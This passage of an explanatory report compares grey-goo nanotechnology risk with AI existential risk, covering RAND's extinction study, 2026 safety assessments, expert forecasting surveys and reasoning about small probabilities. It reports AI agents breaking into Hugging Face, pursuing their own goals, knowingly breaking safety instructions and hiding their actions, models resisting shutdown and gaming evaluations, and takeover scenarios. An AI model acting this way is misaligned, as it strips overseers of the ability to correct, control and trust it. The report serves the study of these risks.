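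80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, published a profile of the same risk with figures from 2022. The profile drew on estimates by Ben Snodin of the research group Rethink Priorities. Snodin guessed a 20 to 70 per cent chance that advanced nanotechnology is possible in principle, and a 4 to 5 per cent chance that it would arrive by 2040. He stressed that the second guess was unstable.

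80,000 Hours recommends the subject only sometimes. It reasons that little money is going into the technology, that work now may be too early to affect its course, and that drawing attention to it might speed up something harmful. It is also unsure whether the technology would make the world more dangerous overall, since better medicine or defensive weapons could reduce other risks.

It says warning signs, such as companies forming around the technology, should appear before the danger does. By that standard, the Canadian Bank Note Company's purchase of Nanofactory Corporation in 2017 was already a warning sign. All four reviews came out before the company's scientists reported placing carbon on silicon.

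None of the four reviews found grey goo impossible. The Royal Society came closest, but it reported only a lack of published evidence. None of them published a check of Freitas's heat calculation, although Finney had raised objections to it within a month. Grey goo received much less scrutiny than mirror bacteria, which specialists examined at length, so people who cite these reviews to dismiss it are relying mostly on a lack of investigation.

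### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

The most direct official-looking test of the AI claim was not a government's idea. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, an American research organisation best known for its work on nuclear strategy, proposed it himself. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician, and describes the 2025 study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

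All three researchers began as sceptics. They hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and widely scattered, and then tried to refute this. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction. They examined three familiar dangers that an AI might exploit, and divided climate into two cases.

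| Means | Could it cause extinction? | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| All of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads | Probably not | The fires would make less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all farmland |
| A combination of engineered diseases | Plausibly | Lethality could approach 100 per cent, but an AI would also have to reach communities that isolated themselves |
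| Faster warming from carbon dioxide | No | People could move as far as the poles |
| Far more powerful greenhouse gases | Yes, in enough quantity | A few hundred million tonnes could leave nowhere habitable, but someone would have to hide the production from international monitors |

A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than that, an attack would have to kill all but about one person in two million, including people on remote islands and at polar stations.

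The amount of greenhouse gas looks too small to make the whole planet uninhabitable. Sulphur hexafluoride, which electricity companies use as an insulator, is one of the most powerful greenhouse gases known. Releasing 300 million tonnes of it would raise its concentration in the air to nearly 12 parts per billion. That would add about 6.6 watts of heating per square metre, less than twice the effect of doubling carbon dioxide, and warm the planet by roughly 5°C. This would be disastrous, but people could still live in the coldest regions. Making the whole planet uninhabitable would probably take several times as much, and 300 million tonnes is already more than 30,000 times the world's annual emissions of the gas. The scenario may still be physically possible, but it would be much harder to hide than Vermeer's comparison with annual plastic production suggests.

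According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team called the greenhouse-gas scenario a "potential falsification" of its hypothesis but found AI's role in it unclear. People could make the gases without AI. AI's role was also limited in the disease scenario, where the team still imagined humans carrying out the attack, according to the Associated Press report carried by ABC News. The team thought current safeguards would stop an AI from causing the use of nuclear weapons, but that this could change if governments included AI in the chain of decisions.

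Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems involved, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to keep working without people, because some survivors would remain after society collapsed

Vermeer considers it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. He still opposes stopping AI development, because people value its benefits and the danger is highly uncertain. He favours AI safety research, fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the worst greenhouse gases and better pandemic monitoring, all of which would be useful even if AI never threatened human extinction.

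The first requirement conflicts with MIRI's argument, in which extinction is a side effect of an AI pursuing other goals. The study also left out new technologies such as nanotechnology, which Vermeer mentions only as a basis for more extreme forecasts. RAND has therefore tested whether an AI could cause human extinction with means that people already understand, which is an important question but a narrower one than whether AI is an existential risk.

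In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaigning non-profit, objected that the study had left out loss of control. It argued that an AI that already governed the world could keep trying to cause extinction for as long as it liked, for example by setting some people against others or having a few people make weapons under a false pretext. This is a fair criticism of RAND's scenarios, in which survivors hide from a sudden attack, but it assumes the AI has already taken control and does not address how likely that is. Permanent loss of control would itself count as an existential catastrophe, so the Observatory's case does not depend on whether the AI then kills people.

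### Loss of control in the assessments of 2026

Governments have given loss of control more attention than extinction. The largest review is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. It grew out of the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. The report reviews existing research and involved no new experiments.

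The International AI Safety Report 2026, published in February, concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape everyone's control with no clear way for people to regain it, but were improving in relevant areas such as working without supervision. It also warned that models were more often distinguishing tests from real use and finding loopholes in evaluations, so a test might miss a dangerous ability. This slightly weakens the report's reassurance, because what researchers know about current capabilities comes largely from tests.

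Seven months later, the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence examined an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. The UN General Assembly had created the panel in August 2025, with 40 members from all regions. Its first brief, which the panel summarised in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), deals entirely with the incident and its implications. Bengio, who also co-chairs this panel, said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system.

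The panel offered two explanations for the incident. The simpler one is that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity, which better practice would fix. The more worrying one is that current training can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. One incident cannot show how often training produces such agents. The panel explicitly declined to predict a severe loss of control or to treat that uncertainty as evidence that systems would remain controllable. It was bolder in places in its public statement, where it said the traditional model of safeguarding was "unravelling".

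Different definitions of loss of control help reconcile the February and September findings. The February report counted a loss of control only if there was no clear path to regaining it, while the UN panel counts any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. Because people did stop OpenAI's agents, the incident is much closer to the UN panel's definition than to the earlier one.

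*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends monitoring AI systems, before any serious harm occurs, for the ability to copy themselves to other computers, resist being shut down, or improve the software through which they act. Taking over would be much harder for a system without these abilities, though having them does not prove that a takeover is coming.

The argument about replacement gets less attention in these documents. The Singapore statement lists replacement as one way people could lose control. February's international report discusses work mainly as a labour-market question. It found no effect on overall employment but some signs of falling demand for people starting out in exposed occupations such as writing. These findings do not show whether a government that no longer needed workers would still listen to them.

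### Money, people and access

The effort on molecular nanotechnology was small. Open Philanthropy reported that in 2013 the Foresight Institute had revenue of $814,135 and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing had $2,194. Snodin estimated that in 2022 the equivalent of about one person was working full time on strategy for advanced nanotechnology. 80,000 Hours thought there should be at least two or three.

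Jones told Open Philanthropy that about £10 million a year for ten years would probably be enough to make progress in the field. In 2023 the British government committed the same total, £100 million, as initial funding for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, which tests leading models, sometimes before their release. RAND has a standing centre for the geopolitics of highly capable AI, and has run a crisis exercise in which participants advised an American president after a cyberattack. A week into the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading through the world's computer networks.

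Even broad surveys of catastrophic risk now tend to include AI and omit nanotechnology. In an assessment of global catastrophic risks sponsored by the US Department of Homeland Security, RAND (2024) examined AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, supervolcanoes, and asteroids and comets, but not nanotechnology.

Reviewers of the nanotechnology claim had no assembler or nanofactory to test, so they could only read about the idea and discuss it. AI reviewers can experiment on working systems, but they often depend on the companies that own those systems. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, RAND researchers note that detecting a loss of control relies on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking. They also found no consensus about which capabilities or warning signs matter most.

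Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #79*, report that the White House announced a framework for evaluating advanced AI but decided not to publish it. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how demanding its tests are.

The reviewers' independence is a problem on both subjects. Open Philanthropy's account of nanotechnology relied on Drexler, and Bengio has led both of the main international assessments of AI while warning publicly about its dangers. Large panels limit any one member's influence, but two panels led by the same person are not fully independent of each other. Some reviewers also have financial ties. Open Philanthropy has long been a major funder of 80,000 Hours, and Politico reported in 2023 that it had given RAND more than $15 million that year for work on AI and biosecurity. Vermeer's team at RAND still started with a sceptical hypothesis and published a conclusion that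 neither side found very satisfying.

### Why AI receives more attention

Evidence accounts for much of the difference. AI systems do skilled work, resist shutdown in some tests and have broken into real companies' computer systems. The nanotechnology claim still depends on machines that nobody has built. A government with a limited number of experts would be right to assign most of them to AI.

The shortage of evidence about nanotechnology partly results from inattention. The American committee recommended experiments in 2006, but in 2015 Open Philanthropy found no focused programme. Drexler thinks disagreement about feasibility discouraged the research that might have resolved it. Jones disagrees, saying that progress was slow because the science is hard and that ordinary nanoscience research had tested relevant ideas all along. The Canadian results suggest that both were partly right,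 because a dedicated group made progress on reactions the field had neglected but took years to place a few carbon atoms in a very cold vacuum.

The speed at which a technology develops also affects how often it is reviewed, separately from the evidence of risk. A review of AI can be out of date within months, so governments keep commissioning new ones. Molecular nanotechnology moved so slowly that waiting for warning signs seemed reasonable. But waiting depends on people watching for those signs, and one full-time person is very little staff for that work.

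Critics suspect that AI companies talk about extinction to make their work look important, but such talk also invites regulation and calls for a halt. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points to opposing pressure from investors and shareholders to build quickly, which plans to sell shares to the public could increase. A company under that pressure might prefer to discuss distant catastrophes in general terms and say less about its own recent test failures.

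The charge fits the companies' public statements better than the official reviews. RAND and the UN panel do not sell AI, and both take the danger seriously without saying it will happen. They may have a less obvious interest, though. Seaton observed of his own working group that a body set up to examine one issue will always call for more research and money to be spent on it, without weighing it against everything else a funder could support. The same is presumably true of panels on AI.

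In nanotechnology, by contrast, few people in the field had a reason to ask for a closer look at the claims. Researchers and companies wanted public money for new materials and electronics, and talk of grey goo threatened that funding. Seaton recalled fears of a fight like the one over genetically modified crops, and said that after the Royal Society's study, anxieties subsided and commercial development went ahead quickly. These incentives do not mean that the academies were wrong about molecular machines.

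A new committee would have more to examine now, and could start with the measured success rates for reactions on silicon. To assess grey goo, it would also need people who understand soil, sea water and immune systems.

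## How likely people say these outcomes are, and how far such numbers can be trusted

The figures people give for grey goo or an AI takeover are judgements, because the probability of human extinction cannot be calculated from how often it has happened. Axios notes that there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing everyone. People in the field call their own guess a "p(doom)". The answers depend heavily on who responds and how the question is worded.

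### Guesses from 2008 and 2020

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, asked people at a conference in Oxford for their best guesses about disasters before 2100. These are some of the median answers, with half of the respondents above each figure and half below:

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons made with molecular nanotechnology | 25% | 10% | 5% |
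| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| The biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Any cause | – | – | 19% |

The respondents thought nanotechnology weapons were ten times as likely to cause extinction as a nanotechnology accident, which fits the view Drexler and Phoenix had reached by 2004. The respondents also thought these weapons were as likely as AI to cause extinction.

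People who attend a conference on global catastrophe are probably more worried about it than most, and one of the talks, by Treder and Phoenix, warned specifically about molecular manufacturing. Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They had left out blank answers, so the medians are too high if some of those meant "zero".

The period such a figure covers matters as much as the figure itself. Sotos started from this survey's 5 per cent chance that AI would kill a billion people by 2100, but deliberately raised it to 5 per cent every year, an annual risk about 90 times as high. In his example with 3,000 dangerous biologists, this cut civilisation's median lifespan from 231 years to 13. The survey's own figure would have cut it to about 195.

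By 2020 AI had become a much greater concern than nanotechnology. In *The Precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, and the chance of one from unaligned AI at one in ten. He gave no separate figure for nanotechnology. Ord wrote that his estimates allowed for people responding to the dangers, and that each could easily be three times too high or too low.

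### Specialists and superforecasters

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, tested whether argument could bring such guesses closer together. Its 169 participants were a mix of specialists in fields such as AI and disease and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The organisers counted an event as a catastrophe if it killed more than 10 per cent of people within five years, and as extinction if fewer than 5,000 survived. The figures for all causes come from the organisers' post *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

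| Median forecast for 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.1% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants had incentives to share their best arguments, but after four months neither side had materially changed the other's views.

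How the two groups were selected may explain part of the gap. Of the specialists, 42 per cent had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes existential risk very seriously, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. The superforecasters had earned their reputations on questions about the near future, where forecasts of little change are usually right.

That habit made their forecasts about AI less accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares forecasts with outcomes for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers were known by 2025. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Specialists had given this a probability of 8.6 per cent and superforecasters 2.3 per cent. Across four measures of AI progress, specialists had given the actual results an average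 probability of 24.6 per cent and superforecasters 9.7 per cent.

This does not show that the specialists were right about extinction, which depends on much more than how quickly AI improves. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both did no better than a simple formula that extended past trends. The people who did best were not consistently more or less worried about extinction than the rest.

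*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The concerned group gave a 40 per cent chance, and the sceptics 30 per cent, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. These forecasts cover a longer period and a broader set of outcomes, so the two groups may disagree less about whether AI is dangerous than about how soon and how completely things could go wrong. The participants also looked for events in the next few years that would settle their disagreement. Learning the answer to one of the more promising questions they found would, on average, narrow their 20-point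 gap by about one percentage point.

People who have not thought much about such risks can give very different answers depending on how they are asked. The tournament's organisers also surveyed college graduates, whose median estimate for extinction caused by AI was 2 per cent. In a follow-up, the organisers first gave examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked people to complete "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. Asking for a percentage may lead people to choose whole numbers, and listing rare events may lead them to choose tiny ones. Specialists with settled views may be harder to sway, but the tournament did not test this.

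### What AI researchers answer

The research group AI Impacts polled AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In the 2023 survey, 1,321 of the 2,778 participants gave a probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) gives the median answer as 5 per cent and the mean as 16.2 per cent. The middle 90 per cent of answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent. Researchers do not agree on any figure, although news reports often quote the 5 per cent as what they think.

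AI Impacts put other versions of the question to other participants. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports a mean of 14.4 per cent for a version that added a limit of 100 years. Another version asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI. That is only one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it cannot be more likely than those outcomes from AI overall, yet the median answer was 10 per cent, twice the median for the broader question. Naming a cause probably makes an outcome easier to imagine. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) cites the finding that between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of participants, depending on the version, gave the outcome at least a 10 per cent chance.

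O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to asking researchers for probabilities at all. They argue that this treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and leaves no room for other concerns. In mid-2024 they asked more than 4,000 researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3 per cent named existential risk, while 10.6 per cent named malicious use, 8.8 per cent misinformation and 7.1 per cent jobs. Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* likewise say that speculation about the future distracts from harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

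The two surveys are compatible. Someone can think AI has a 5 per cent chance of causing extinction and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. O'Donovan and colleagues also counted worries about "alignment and control" separately, at 4 per cent, although some of those people may have had a loss of human control in mind. Their survey shows what researchers care about most but is little evidence of how likely they think extinction is. Only about 5 per cent of the people they invited completed it, and the 2022 AI Impacts survey had a response rate of 17 per cent, so both may misrepresent the views of researchers who did not reply.

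Who is asked can affect the results more than how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of an audience at Harvard that used nearly the same question as the AI Impacts survey. Before the event, the median answer was between 40 and 60 per cent. The audience had chosen to attend a discussion of existential risk. They also picked from ranges instead of writing in a number, and AI had advanced since 2023. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting for leaders in work on existential risk gave a median of 25 per cent for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, with answers from 5 to 95 per cent. Their answers did not all mean the same thing. One person put extinction below 10 per cent but thought disempowerment quite likely, and another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still shaped it.

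*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the least concerned experts were also the least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety. They might worry more if they learned about these ideas, or they may never have studied them because they found the danger implausible. This makes it hard to choose between the more and less concerned experts based on how much they know.

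Asking AI systems does not help either. Kauk asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question. Their median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers ranged from 3.5 to 15.8 per cent. The models learned from much of the same writing, probably including the surveys of experts, so their answers are not independent.

### The newest surveys

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts in late 2025. Over three rounds, the experts saw one another's anonymous reasoning and could revise their answers. They gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a "catastrophic" outcome within five years if organisations carried on as usual. A million deaths or a loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, so an expensive computer failure that killed nobody could qualify.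 This threshold helps explain why the result sounds far more alarming than those of the earlier surveys.

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel, which Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, launched with 339 experts. In May and June 2026 it asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that killed more than 10 per cent of people, the same threshold as in the 2022 tournament. The medians in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* depend on how fast AI progresses up to 2030:

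| Experts' median chance of an AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI remains an assistant to human workers | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Someone who thought these two futures equally likely, and ignored the possibilities between them, would put the chance by 2100 at 6 per cent. This is not an estimate of existential risk, because a catastrophe on this scale could leave more than seven billion people alive, and machines could take control without killing anyone.

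The panel's forecasts are also easy to misread. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert thought 23 per cent of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed the "rapid" scenario. The institute first reported this as a 23 per cent probability of rapid progress, and corrected it after readers objected. The two are different, because if every expert were certain that exactly 23 per cent of the panel would choose "rapid", the average would be the same, but there would be no chance of a majority choosing it.

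Superforecasters no longer predict later dates for human-level AI than experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in spring 2026 the superforecasters' median date, if human-level AI arrives this century, was 2047, while the experts' was 2050. Both groups' dates may still be too late. The experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would be able to complete, with 80 per cent reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

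Individual researchers sometimes give much higher figures. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who put the chance of human extinction at about 50 per cent but gave no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Averaging these figures would be meaningless because they cover different periods and conditions.

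### When a reassuring argument may be wrong

Physicists had to deal with a similar problem when critics feared that particle colliders might make a black hole, or a strange form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. They answered with calculations that gave extremely low probabilities. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that such a calculation only gives the chance of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability is

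P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Here X is the catastrophe, A means that the argument is sound, and the upright bar means "given that". Suppose a report calculates a risk of one in a billion. If there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe if it is, then

P(X) = 10^-9 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 10^-5

The risk is about one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues assume a lower risk of one in 1,000 if the argument is flawed, and get an overall risk of one in a million. That assumed risk affects the result most directly and is the hardest number to justify.

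Scientific arguments are flawed often enough to affect how far their risk estimates can be trusted. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. One collider analysis took about 30 steps to show that the yearly risk was below two in a billion. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the argument would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of being wrong.

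The collider argument did contain a mistake. It treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would be here to ask if the Earth had been destroyed. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected this in 2005, after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected limit on the risk was even lower, so a flaw in a reassuring argument doesn't mean the danger is real.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10^-40 for a black-hole disaster at a later collider. No one can be that sure of not having made a mistake. A second, independent argument for safety is more reassuring than an even smaller probability from the first. If two independent arguments each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million.

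Freitas's reassurance about grey goo must also be adjusted for the chance that his argument is wrong. He gave no probability, but suppose his argument, if sound, means that people would fail to stop an outbreak only one time in 1,000. If the argument has an even chance of being sound, and people would fail 20 per cent of the time if it is not, the overall chance of failure is about 10 per cent. An even chance is generous, since his 20-month estimate assumed more heat than living matter could release, and his airborne replicators would leave only hours of warning.

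This 10 per cent would apply only after someone had built and released the machines. The difficulty of building them and the lack of a reason to do so are reassuring regardless of his heat calculation. If the chance of a release were one in 1,000, the total risk would be one in 10,000.

The formula also lowers very confident predictions of disaster. Suppose extinction is 95 per cent likely if MIRI's argument about superintelligence is sound and 5 per cent likely if it is not. A reader who gave the argument an even chance of being sound would put the chance of extinction at 50 per cent.

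### Long chains and alternative routes

In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated the risk from power-seeking AI by 2070 by multiplying six premises. Each probability assumed that the earlier premises were true:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

The method shows where people disagree, but the result is very sensitive to the figures used. Raising each of the first five by ten percentage points gives 12 per cent, and lowering each by ten gives less than 2 per cent. Carlsmith later raised the total to more than 10 per cent.

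Long chains of steps tend to look improbable. Ten steps with an 80 per cent chance each have a combined chance of only 11 per cent, and few people feel comfortable giving a step 99 per cent even when that is justified. People may also judge each step by itself and forget to assume that the earlier ones have happened. In the grey goo argument, a group that had spent years building machines able to live on natural materials (N2) might have done so because it meant to release them. The release of replicators (N4) would then be much more likely given N2, even if it seems unlikely by itself.

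A chain also covers only one route to a disaster. Carlsmith's figure leaves out people who use AI as a weapon, and the gradual loss of influence to obedient machines. If there are several independent routes, the chance that at least one leads to disaster is one minus the chance that none does. Five such routes, each with a 3 per cent chance, give a combined chance of 14 per cent.

Adding routes to disaster can overstate the danger, just as a long chain of steps can understate it. If each of the 18 risks in the survey by Saeri and colleagues had exactly a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 per cent. But the survey lists dangerous capabilities separately from weapons and cyberattacks, and one attack could count as both. People also tend to give higher estimates when a danger is divided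 into more named parts, as Sandberg and Bostrom warned in 2008. And a new route adds little if disaster is already likely. In Sotos's extreme example, people have a 99 per cent chance of ending civilisation within 20 years, so a superintelligence could add at most one percentage point.

### The sinking ship

In 2023, after the computational physicist criticized Yudkowsky's nanotechnology scenario, people disputed whether anyone should change their mind about the risk when one proposed route to catastrophe fails. One reader compared the situation to a passenger who keeps saying that a ship will sink because its boilers will explode. When an expert explains that the boilers are fine, the passenger says the ship will still sink because it will hit a sandbar. The reader wrote that the passenger could be right, but that people should notice the change of reason and trust the prediction somewhat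 less.

Another reader answered that the real prediction was that someone aboard wanted to sink the ship, and the boilers were only an example of how they might do it. A third said that ruling out the boilers would not measurably change their estimate. The first side replied that if the ten clearest ways to sink the ship all turned out to be impossible, everyone should worry less, so ruling out one of them should count for something.

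How much it should count depends on what else the person believes. Suppose two people both give nanotechnology a 60 per cent chance of working as a weapon for a hostile superintelligence, but disagree about its other options:

| | Some other route works | At least one route works | After ruling out nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who relies on nanotechnology | 10% | 64% | 10% |
| Person who sees many other routes | 80% | 92% | 80% |

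Both should become less confident, but the first should change their mind almost completely. The second person's change is probably too small, because the table treats the routes as independent. If nanotechnology fails because experiments are slow and theory is unreliable, other new technologies may fail for the same reason. Suppose the second person thought it equally likely that a superintelligence would find powerful new weapons easily or with great difficulty. If they gave nanotechnology a 60 per cent chance of working if such weapons were easy to find and 10 per cent if they were very hard to find, learning that it doesn't work would cut their probability that the weapons are easy to find from 50 to 31 per cent.

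Researchers have repeatedly placed carbon atoms on silicon since the 2023 criticism, so anyone who became less worried about AI because of that criticism should now become slightly more worried again. Neither the criticism nor the later results affect the argument that people could lose control by being replaced, because that argument doesn't depend on a weapon.

### Tiny probabilities and precaution

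One way to weigh a small risk is to multiply its probability by the harm. Ord and colleagues do this with the 6.5 billion people alive when they wrote, so a one-in-100,000 chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as 65,000 certain deaths, and much worse if future generations count. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) applies similar reasoning to the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. A warning deserves a serious answer at a lower probability when the possible disaster is greater.

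The main objection is known as "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger with no weapon asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward. A large enough promise makes handing over the wallet look like a good bet, however little you believe the stranger. By the same reasoning, anyone who can imagine a big enough catastrophe could demand almost any sacrifice to prevent it.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is true of most of the surveys, although the sceptics in the 22-person project gave only 0.12 per cent, and the college graduates' median fell to 1 in 30 million when the question was reworded. The reply works less well for grey goo, because the true probability might be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion, and that difference changes the expected deaths by a factor of a million.

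Ord and colleagues also answer the objection that their method would forbid even dropping a pencil. They reply that nobody knows of any way a dropped pencil could destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as dangerous and the two risks cancel out. Grey goo deserves more attention because it has a proposed mechanism, but the mechanism doesn't show which policy is safer. If Freitas and Merkle are right that a ban would mainly stop the people who might build defences, counting the billions of lives at stake makes the ban look worse.

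The precautionary principle is meant to guide decisions without relying on such uncertain numbers. In the version that governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to delay cost-effective action against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. Stronger versions would forbid an activity until its supporters had shown it to be safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that a strong version forbids everything, including doing nothing, because every choice carries some risk. For example, a ban on advanced AI might prevent a catastrophe, but it might also delay treatments that would save millions of lives.

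The objection is weaker when a precaution requires little sacrifice. Freitas's proposed moratorium on machines that forage and copy themselves would rule out almost nothing useful. A worldwide halt to advanced AI would sacrifice far more, so the case for it depends much more on whether the chance of disaster is closer to 0.1 per cent or 10 per cent.
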